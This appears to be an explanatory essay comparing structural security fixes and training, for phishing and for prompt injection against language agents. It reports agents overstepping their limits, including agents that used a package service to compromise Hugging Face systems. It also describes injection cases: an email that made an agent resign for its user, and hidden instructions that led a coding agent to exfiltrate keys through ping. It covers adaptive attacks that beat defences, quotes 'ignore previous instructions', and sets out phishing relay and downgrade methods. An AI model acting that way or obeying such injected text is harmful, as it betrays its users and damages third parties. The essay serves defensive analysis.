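# Security fixes that removed human judgment from the loop, and what they imply for language agents

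## Security decisions that depend on judgment, and how a design can remove them

Many attacks on computer systems succeed because someone makes a mistake, such as typing a password into a counterfeit page or forgetting to check the length of an input. Security engineers can use training and warnings to help people decide better, or they can change the system so that the attack fails whatever people decide. They have taken the second approach against several common attacks, including stolen logins, malicious database queries and malicious office documents. Builders of language agents now face the same choice. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. They read text written by strangers, and some of it contains instructions to the agent.

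An employee who follows an emailed link to a login page has to decide whether the page is real. Experts get this wrong too, as Troy Hunt describes in *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* (2025). Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that alerts people when their data leaks. While jet-lagged, he followed a link to mailchimp-sso.com, which posed as his newsletter provider, and entered his password and a one-time code. The attacker's software relayed both to the real site and exported about 16,000 subscriber records before he could change the password. His password manager had not filled in the password, because the domain did not match the stored one. He typed it by hand anyway, since many legitimate companies register customers on one domain and log them in on another.

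An agent that works through an inbox has to decide whether to follow instructions it finds in an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a failure that the company's automated attacker found while testing its browser agent. The attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

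Hunt's software could detect that two domain names didn't match. The wording of the resignation email contained no such clear signal, and an agent that handles email must sometimes do what an email asks. But the software around the agent could identify the sentence as coming from an email rather than from the user. Several defences now under study rely on that distinction.

### How text turns into an action

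A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how developers let a model take actions. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools that describes the inputs each one takes. The model responds with a structured request, such as the name of an email tool with an address and a message body. The application's code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and either requests another tool or gives its final answer.

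The result of a tool call enters the same conversation as the user's instructions. If the tool fetched a web page, whatever the page's author wrote helps determine what the model does next. But the model's request has no effect until some code runs it, and ordinary software can inspect the request and refuse it first. Where that check must happen depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers and has usually finished before the developer's application sees anything, so a check inside the application would come too late.

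Prompt injection exploits the shared conversation by putting instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them. Researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that a third party could attack remotely by planting instructions where an application would later retrieve them. It listed many routes, including web pages that the attacker pushes up the search rankings, emails, code in public repositories, and snippets that users copy from a website and paste into a chat. It found that text invisible to a human reader could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. A short injection can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and an agent that both reads and sends email could spread an injection from inbox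 to inbox like a worm.

All of this is untrusted text, meaning any content an agent reads that did not come from its user or operator. A model cannot simply disregard orders in such text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why with the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence ordering approval. The model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark passages as data and train the model to respect the marks, which makes attacks harder but does not create a firm boundary. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve this problem. OpenAI expects much the same and compares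 prompt injection to the scams that still work on people.

### Users' judgment and programmers' judgment

Some of the older attacks rely on a user's mistake, and others on a programmer's. Fake login pages, links to unfamiliar websites, and macros (small programs inside office documents) all require the user to decide whether to trust them. Attacks that use memory errors or database queries involve no decision by the user. Instead, the attacker exploits a programmer's mistake by sending input that the computer runs as a command.

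The standard remedies for such slips are W^X, a rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable but not both, and queries whose structure the programmer fixes before any outside input arrives. Both protected people mainly by removing reliance on careful programmers, so their success is limited evidence about users. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) reviews a decade of work at Google to shift responsibility for safety from individual programmers to languages, libraries and build tools. It reports near-zero remaining rates for some common classes of defect, across hundreds of applications and thousands of developers. But Google chooses the tools its developers use, whereas nobody has comparable control over what the public opens and clicks.

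An agent, awkwardly, occupies both positions. It reads messages as a user does, and it composes commands and queries as a programmer does.

### What makes a fix structural

A structural fix is a change to a system that stops a kind of attack whether or not the person or model under attack judges correctly. It has to meet four conditions:

1. There is a fact that a machine can check, such as the domain name of a page.
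2. Every request has to pass the check.
3. The system refuses unless the check succeeds.
4. The person whom the attacker is deceiving has no way to override the refusal.

Half of this list is fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, they add, and designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

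Security engineers use the term reference monitor for a component that checks every requested action against a policy and that nothing can bypass. For an agent, this component sits outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, allows the monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway for tools and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they catch every action that matters for security.

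Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "fail-safe defaults" for refusing access unless the check succeeds. They favor this design because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains. If it grants access except where a rule forbids it, a mistake lets somebody in and may go unnoticed. A prompt injection filter that blocks known phrases is a modern example of the second design. David C warns that a developer can block "ignore previous instructions", but there are endless ways to reword it.

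A system that refuses by default can still be attacked through its exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. By mistake, it allowed the network command ping to run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that ping performs.

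Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, a component gets only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage when a check lets the wrong thing through, though it does not stop an attack. The principle is hard to apply to agents because their tasks come in loose natural language and change as the work goes on, whereas the developer of a conventional app knows in advance what the app is for.

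The other two conditions, a checkable fact and no override, come more from research on how people behave. Saltzer and Schroeder were not trying to remove people. Their glossary includes "prescript", a rule meant to discourage abuse by requiring human judgment before access. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), asks when a design should rely on such judgment at all. In her procedure, the designer lists every point where security depends on a person, tries to automate each one, works out how people might fail at the tasks that remain, and only then looks for ways to support them, such as training and better warnings. The steps can be repeated, so a designer who rejected an imperfect automatic check may return to it after finding that people do even worse.

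Cranor does not think every decision can be automated, because some depend on context that a computer cannot easily capture. Her example is whether an email attachment looks suspicious in the circumstances. A language agent faces a similar problem. Whether it should follow an instruction in an email depends on what the user wanted, and a rule that it must never act on anything it reads would prevent it from learning how to use a service from technical documentation.

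Her main example is the browser warning about suspected phishing sites. She argues that the browser should block the page outright if false alarms are rare enough and the danger is serious enough, though browser vendors at the time believed they had to let users proceed. That option made the warning less convincing to one participant in a user study, who saw it and "figured it couldn't be that bad".

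At least one internet standard has since tried to stop users from clicking through security warnings. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012) lets a website declare that browsers must reach it only over an encrypted connection. If something is then wrong with the connection, the standard recommends that the browser end it with "no user recourse". However, until the browser has made one secure connection to the site, it may not know of the declaration, and the old warning can still appear.

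Hunt's password manager shows how much the override matters. It checked the right fact and, by default, withheld the password. But Hunt could still type the password into the page himself, and the attacker had already fooled him.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every request and still go wrong if it checks the wrong fact. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

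Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them all. The compiler could not refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to put output there. It could not refuse names in its own directory either, because someone with proper access might want a file there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever a new one was added. The code was correct until the company gave the compiler an extra permission.

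Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which applied to a particular file. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no token for it, so the compiler no longer needs to check file names.

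An agent with access to a mailbox is a deputy of this kind. Summarising a stranger's email is fairly harmless until the agent can also send messages or move money, much as the compiler was harmless before it got its licence. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Hardy could separate the compiler's two authorities because one part of the code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, but a model's request comes out of the whole conversation at once. David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do, and repeats a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes.

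The software around an agent can also become a deputy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off, had no direct access to the open internet. But they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents used this service to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

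### Displacement

Even when a fix meets all four conditions, saying that it "ended" an attack means only that one technique stopped working. Attackers still want the money or the data, and they may switch to a technique that the defence doesn't block, which is called displacement. For instance, one-time codes made a stolen password insufficient on its own, so phishers began using sites like the one that caught Hunt, which pass on the code as soon as the victim types it.

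Criminologists have studied displacement for decades in burglary and other physical crime, and they find it in only a minority of the cases they measure. About as often, nearby places that got no protection also benefit. It is uncertain how far this applies to computers, since an online attacker can change methods without leaving the desk. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", can create false confidence in the system as a whole. Anyone judging a fix therefore needs to know both how often the blocked technique still works and what happened to the total harm.

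## What training achieves in people and in language models

Employers commonly respond to phishing with training. In the usual form, embedded training, an organisation sends its staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake. Developers similarly train language models on examples of injected instructions, so that the models learn to carry on with the user's task. Against attacks that stay the same, training has much larger effects on models than on people, but it has protected models poorly when attackers could experiment on them.

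### Phishing exercises at work

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed an eight-month experiment conducted in 2023 on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. About once a month, each employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails, and failed the test by clicking the link. The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw training, which was either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and either generic or tailored to the email that had just fooled them. Within each group, the order of the emails varied between employees, so that a run of easy emails would not be mistaken for learning.

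Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, averaged over the ten emails. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a notice about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. On the vacation email, the control group failed 31.0% of the time and the trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%. Since a real attacker chooses which email to send, the results for the most tempting email probably reflect the danger better than the average does.

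An attacker can also keep trying. Fewer than 10% of employees clicked on a fake email in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth, including hundreds who avoided seven of the emails and fell for the last.

Hospital staff also had to take a yearly online security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. People who had finished it within the past month did about as well as people who had last taken it over a year ago. Because the course was compulsory, this part of the study had no control group and cannot rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But in earlier research, scores on security quizzes fell back within months, which makes a lasting benefit unlikely.

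The embedded training had little chance to work, because few people read it. Only those who click see the training page, typically about a tenth of recipients in any one exercise. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They completed first sessions no more often than later ones, so fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate.

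People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than colleagues who received the same kind of training but never finished it. Ho and colleagues caution that people who complete an optional exercise may be more careful to begin with. They add that this may not fully explain the difference, because people who completed the static training did no better than people who abandoned it. However, finishing the static training only required clicking a button at the bottom of the page, while finishing the interactive exercise required answering every question, so the people who finished the interactive one may have been a more diligent group.

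*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes an experiment with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, which required employees to finish the training they were assigned. Before the test email arrived, some had to watch lectures and take a quiz, others had to do interactive exercises as well, and a control group received no training. Neither kind of training significantly changed how often people clicked on the email or reported it. But the control group had only 462 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the hospital's. As at the hospital, click rates clearly depended on the email, at 7% for those that were easy to recognize as phishing and 15% for those that were hard.

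### When training backfires

In one large experiment, employees who received training did worse than those who didn't. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a company with businesses in logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, the company sent each employee eight fake phishing emails. It randomly assigned half of them to see a training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the untrained half. The gap was wider for dangerous actions such as entering a password or enabling a macro, at 2,730 against 2,155.

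The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack. This explanation is tentative, since only 151 of the 1,000 people sent the questionnaire completed it. A smaller follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find a small benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees who received only emails warning of consequences for future failures improved just as much, so the lessons may add little to a reminder that phishing exists.

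Lain and colleagues had much better results with warnings. A banner calling an email suspicious cut clicks by about two-thirds, whether or not it listed the reasons. But the company put these banners on fake phishing emails it had written itself, so the result shows that people heed accurate warnings. In ordinary use, a filter first has to identify the phishing emails, and it will miss some.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied what happens after a click, using the records of 19,341 faculty and staff at an American university who received 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of this difference arises because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking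 and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The effect was larger when the next email used similar tricks, and slightly larger among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page than among those who left within ten.

The chance of another click depended on the design of the page. On the study's upper estimate, a click followed by a basic page raised that chance by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points if the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, if it also urged people to report suspicious emails.

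This is encouraging for employers who already run such exercises, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the university did not assign page designs at random. Every page that dealt with emotions or shortcuts followed an email that played on curiosity, and curiosity emails led to less repeat clicking in any case. An increase of zero means only that clicking once did not make people more likely to click again, not that the page protected them.

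### Why earlier studies were more positive

Most earlier studies found that training worked, but many were done in laboratories with volunteers who had agreed to spend time on the lessons. Volunteers in one such study trained for about 15 minutes, whereas half of the hospital's training sessions ended within seconds.

*Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) is among the studies that report positive results from real workplaces. Ho and colleagues point out that it tracked failure rates over time without a true control group. An organisation that sent the hospital's vacation email in January and its Outlook email in June would see its failure rate fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

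*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) reported that continuous training halved the rate of successful compromises within six months. The study covered more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations, who received over 13,000 simulated emails. That effect is much larger than any found in the randomised experiments. To attribute it to training, one would need to know how untrained employees responded to the same emails over the same months.

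The randomised experiments tested the kinds of training that companies buy, so they don't show that people are unteachable. Individual lessons from a live instructor might do better. But Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with a limited budget would probably gain more from technical measures, such as password managers and physical security keys for logging in.

### Training models to resist injected instructions

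Training works more reliably on models than on people. A developer shows a model many examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its responses improve. The model cannot skip the training, and the result carries over to every copy. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to respect the marks that separate instructions from data, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

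That test used a fixed collection of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model.

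Their automated attacks all worked by trial and error. A program proposed some attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on its successes. A third used the target model's internal calculations to work out which words to change, though they found this method unreliable. They also ran a public competition in which more than 500 people tried to write attacks by hand.

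| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, refined against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | 100% |
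| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

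The tests differ between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. But most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the AgentDojo benchmark's own fixed attacks.

Many of the successful attacks resemble good phishing emails. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching was disguised as an access policy that required the agent to complete a credential check before carrying out the user's request. The check involved inviting an outsider to the company's Slack workspace. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, but this did not help because the agent treated the invitation as a step towards fulfilling it. StruQ trains the model on known attacks, but this did not prepare it for a fake system message saying that the software needed a validation word at the start of the answer.

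Detectors had trouble for the same reason. One attack that got past the Protect AI detector was a note about a new company policy that required deleting a certain file to reschedule a meeting. The wording is not obviously malicious, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block many genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These experiments show that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but not how often that happens in practice. The researchers used plenty of computing power, and in some tests they could see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not. But people did better than automated search. In a subset of the tests that both attempted, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded every time.

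Nasr and colleagues do not conclude that training is useless. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, instead of using a fixed set, but it protected only against the types of attack used in training.

### Current attack success rates

The leading commercial models have improved quickly. In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong injection attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers allowed 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%. Those two models are now several releases old, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the companies stand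 today.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July 2026, the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts was 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

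Progress has not been steady from one model to the next. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) The analysis also found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. In September 2026, Anthropic described the next version, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

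Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing, so a test of coding can badly understate the risk of letting a model operate a desktop. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

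### What happens over repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers limited comfort if the attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate per attempt:

- 10 attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success.
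- 69 attempts give an even chance.
- 100 attempts give a 63.4% chance.
- 300 attempts give a 95.1% chance.

Real attempts are not independent. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, from which the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half of all situations had a 2% success rate per attempt and the other half were completely safe, the average for a single attempt would still be 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only 43% of situations.

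The formula can also underestimate the risk. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, but the programs that Nasr and colleagues built improved by learning from their failures. For Opus 5, a 2.0% success rate over 15 independent attempts would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt and 13% over 100 attempts. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how varied the situations are and how much the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

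Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. At a success rate of 0.1%, an injection that reaches 100,000 agents would compromise 100 of them on average. Most email scams make money this way.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The hospital and the other employers ran their phishing experiments with fixed emails, many of them templates from a vendor's library, so their results are more comparable to the fixed tests on which Meta SecAlign scored 2% than to the adaptive attacks. On that comparison, trained models do far better than trained staff. Nobody has tested thousands of versions of an email on one employee, adjusting each according to how close the last one came, and the employee would soon notice and report it.

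Such reports can protect the whole workforce. Lain and colleagues estimate that if phishers targeted 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report the email, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of their combinations of email and training type, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it. Training did not significantly increase this share. These early reports happen because an email that fools one employee makes another suspicious.

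Copies of a model have the same weights, so a prompt injection that works on one copy is likely to work on many others. Results still differ somewhat, because a model's output varies by chance and each user gives it a different task, but they are similar enough for an attacker to test injections in advance. The attacker can open an account with the same service, or download the model if its developer has released the weights, and refine an injection until it works. They may then make only one attempt against the victim, so a limit on attempts against each user would do little to stop them. Testing is harder when a product adds its own filters and tools, and a developer may notice someone testing injections on its service, though not on a downloaded copy.

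Identical copies are also easier to fix. Once a developer learns of an attack, it can train the next version to resist it and replace every copy at once. An employer has to teach each person separately, and Tóth found that awareness fluctuated as employees left and new ones arrived. But every copy remains vulnerable until somebody discovers the attack and the developer trains against it.

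## Login keys that work only on the right website

Ho and colleagues preferred security keys to more phishing training. A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that uses cryptography to prove a user's identity to a website. A passkey works the same way but can also be stored on a phone or computer, and it often replaces the password. Both follow standards from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body whose members include Apple, Google and Microsoft. Security keys and passkeys defeat ordinary phishing because the login depends on a secret that the user never sees and so cannot give away.

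### How a fake site relays a one-time code

Many websites ask for a one-time code after the password. The code shows that whoever typed it had recent access to the user's phone, but not which website they typed it into. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* that an app that generates codes cannot detect which domain a phishing victim is visiting.

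An attacker exploits this by running two logins at once. The victim types a password into the fake page, and the attacker's software enters it on the real site. When the real site asks for a code, the fake page asks the victim for it and the software passes it on. The real site receives the right password and code and lets the attacker in, which is how Hunt lost his mailing list.

*Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* (Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues, 2021) calls the technique real-time phishing and notes that off-the-shelf tools such as Evilginx automate it. Short expiry times do little to stop software that forwards a code within seconds. Codes from an app typically change every 30 to 60 seconds, while those in text messages can stay valid for hours or days.

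Some services send a prompt to the user's phone instead, showing the location and type of the device that is logging in. An attentive user may notice that the device is in another country. But the user still has to decide whether to approve the login, and they believe they are logging in to the real site.

### Registration and login with a key

The Google engineers who designed security keys did not expect users to spot fake sites. In *Security Keys*, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues (2016) thought virtually anyone might land on a malicious page by accident. Because skilled attackers can imitate both a site's appearance and its address, the engineers wrote, "we assume that most users will fall for this trick". They wanted a device that was "brainless" to use and difficult to use insecurely.

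Their design relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A user first registers the device with a website:

1. The website sends the browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes a digest of the challenge to the device, along with the website's origin. The origin is the scheme, host name and port that identify a website to a browser, as in https://bank.com.
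3. The device creates a new key pair for that origin. It returns the public key and a label called a key handle.
4. The website stores the public key and the handle with the user's account.

Later logins use the same pair:

1. The website sends a fresh challenge and the stored handle.
2. The browser adds the origin of the page that is actually open.
3. The device looks up the handle. If it does not recognise the handle, or if the handle belongs to another origin, it refuses. Otherwise it waits for the user to touch it and then signs.
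4. The website checks the signature against the stored public key and confirms that the signed challenge is the one it just sent.

Because every login has a new challenge, an attacker gains nothing by recording an old signature. The touch stops software on the computer from using the device while its owner is away. Each signature includes a counter that goes up with every use, so if a website receives a lower count than before, somebody may have cloned the device. Each account has its own key pair, so comparing public keys does not reveal that two websites share a user.

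### Where the lookalike site fails

Lang and colleagues give bamk.com as an example of a clever imitation. Suppose Ana has registered her security key at https://bank.com, and a phisher sends her a link to https://bamk.com. She mistakes the page for her bank's and types her password. The phisher's software enters it at the real bank, which replies with a challenge and the handle for Ana's key. The software forwards both to the fake page, which prompts Ana to touch her key, and she is willing to do so.

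But her browser reports that the request comes from https://bamk.com. The key checks the handle, which belongs to https://bank.com, and does not sign. The phisher can put any text or logo on the fake page but can't change the origin, because the browser fills it in.

The phisher might instead persuade Ana to register her key with bamk.com. The key would then sign requests from that site, but with a different private key, and the bank would reject the signature because it doesn't match the public key on file. Either way, the login fails even though Ana still thinks she is talking to her bank. *On Security Tokens* (Schneier on Security, 2019) quotes Mark Risher of Google as saying that the site now "has to prove itself to the key".

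Hunt's password manager also compared domain names, and he overrode it by typing the password himself. Ana cannot override the check on her device, because the private key never leaves it and there is no code for her to read out. The protection depends on the browser reporting the true origin. Malicious software that controls the browser could report a false one, though it would still need Ana to touch the device.

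### The evidence from Google

The best-known evidence comes from Google, which began requiring employees to use security keys instead of one-time codes in early 2017. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that phishers had not taken over the work account of any of Google's more than 85,000 employees since then. A company spokesperson told the site that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change.

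This is a company's statement to a journalist, and it leaves out how many accounts phishers took over in earlier years, which we would need for a comparison. It cannot cover takeovers that nobody noticed, and it does not concern attacks on employees by other means, such as malicious software. Requiring keys was also unusually easy at Google, which gave employees about two each on average and ran its own support desk for anyone who lost one.

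Lang and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the same rollout, when more than 50,000 employees had keys, and found that keys were more convenient than one-time codes. Over the period they examined, 3% of logins with codes failed, while none with keys did. Logging in also took less time with keys, and the support desk estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Most security measures take some of their users' time or attention, so this convenience probably helped employees accept the keys. The researchers did not try to measure the gain in security, because it consisted of attacks that did not happen.

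When a login looks suspicious, Google requires an extra proof of identity, called a login challenge. Doerfler and colleagues examined more than 350,000 real attempts from early 2018 to hijack accounts belonging to members of the public, and counted how often the attacker failed the challenge. Some attempts came from ordinary phishing and others from attackers who had targeted a particular person.

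| Login challenge | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the last login location | 10% | Too few to report |
| Code from an app | 94% (±7 points) | Too few to report |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% (±28 points) | 2 of 2 |

The difference between text messages and prompts is reliable because it rests on many attempts. The figures for security keys are not reliable, since a margin of error of 28 points implies a sample of only about a dozen phishing attempts. Google's *New research* (2019), the blog post that announced the results, reported that "zero users" who relied exclusively on keys fell victim to targeted phishing, but it did not mention that the sample contained only two attacks on accounts with keys.

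One-time codes did well against ordinary phishing, probably because many phishers at the time collected passwords without relaying codes. Relay tools have since become easier to use, so the 96% figure may be too high for today. With keys, a relayed login fails because of how the signature works, so the argument for them doesn't depend on what phishers do in a given year. Google's numbers are consistent with that argument but add little support to it.

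Doerfler and colleagues counted an attempt as stopped if the attacker failed the challenge, gave up, or skipped it to try a different one. In about a quarter of the phishing attempts challenged with a security key, the attacker skipped that challenge.

### The weaker route beside the key

People lose keys, break them and leave them at home. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when a login challenge required it. Websites therefore keep a weaker fallback, such as a text-message code, for when a security key can't be used. Schneier on Security quotes the writer Cory Doctorow warning that most keys are probably backed up by a password, a code or an administrator whom an attacker can persuade.

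Ulqinaku and colleagues checked the 100 most visited websites and found that 23 supported security keys. All 23 also let users log in with a weaker method, and most required users to set up the weaker method before they could add a key.

The researchers then tested whether a phisher could get people to use the fallback. Their fake Google page asked for the password and the key, ignored the key's response, and then asked for a code from an app. In a real attack, the phisher would meanwhile have chosen the code as the login method on Google's own site. The fake page used a sentence from Google's real one, saying that "this extra step" helped confirm the user's identity. A user who had just touched a key could mistake this third step for added security.

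They recruited 51 people in Ottawa and Zürich to play a new employee working through a week's email. Four of the 15 messages led to the fake page. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the participants to find out whether they had noticed anything wrong:

- 28 participants (55%) entered their login details and had not noticed the phishing.
- 17 (33%) entered their details even though they could later name a phishing email or a genuine warning sign.
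- 5 (10%) noticed and entered nothing.
- 1 (2%) entered nothing but had not noticed either.

The often-quoted figure of 55% is cautious, as 45 of the 51 gave away their details. The researchers looked for anyone who would have fallen for the page if the key hadn't stopped them, and found nobody.

The setting probably made the attack easier. Participants were protecting an invented employee's account, many had never used a security key, and they were instructed to use the code app if they had technical difficulties. The study also had no comparison group without keys. It shows the downgrade can fool people, but 55% is not a good estimate of how often it would fool experienced users on their own accounts.

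The attack has since become easier to automate. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity firm flags FIDO authentication downgrade phishing attack risk*, the security company Proofpoint built an add-on for Evilginx in 2025 that forces the victim onto a weaker login method and captures the resulting code. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use it, possibly because so many accounts had no key to get around.

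Attackers can also exploit the process for setting up or replacing a key. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* describes services that let anyone with just the password create a new passkey. A phisher who steals the password can then add their own passkey and use it to get back in. Account recovery has the same weakness if a service will reset everything in response to an emailed link.

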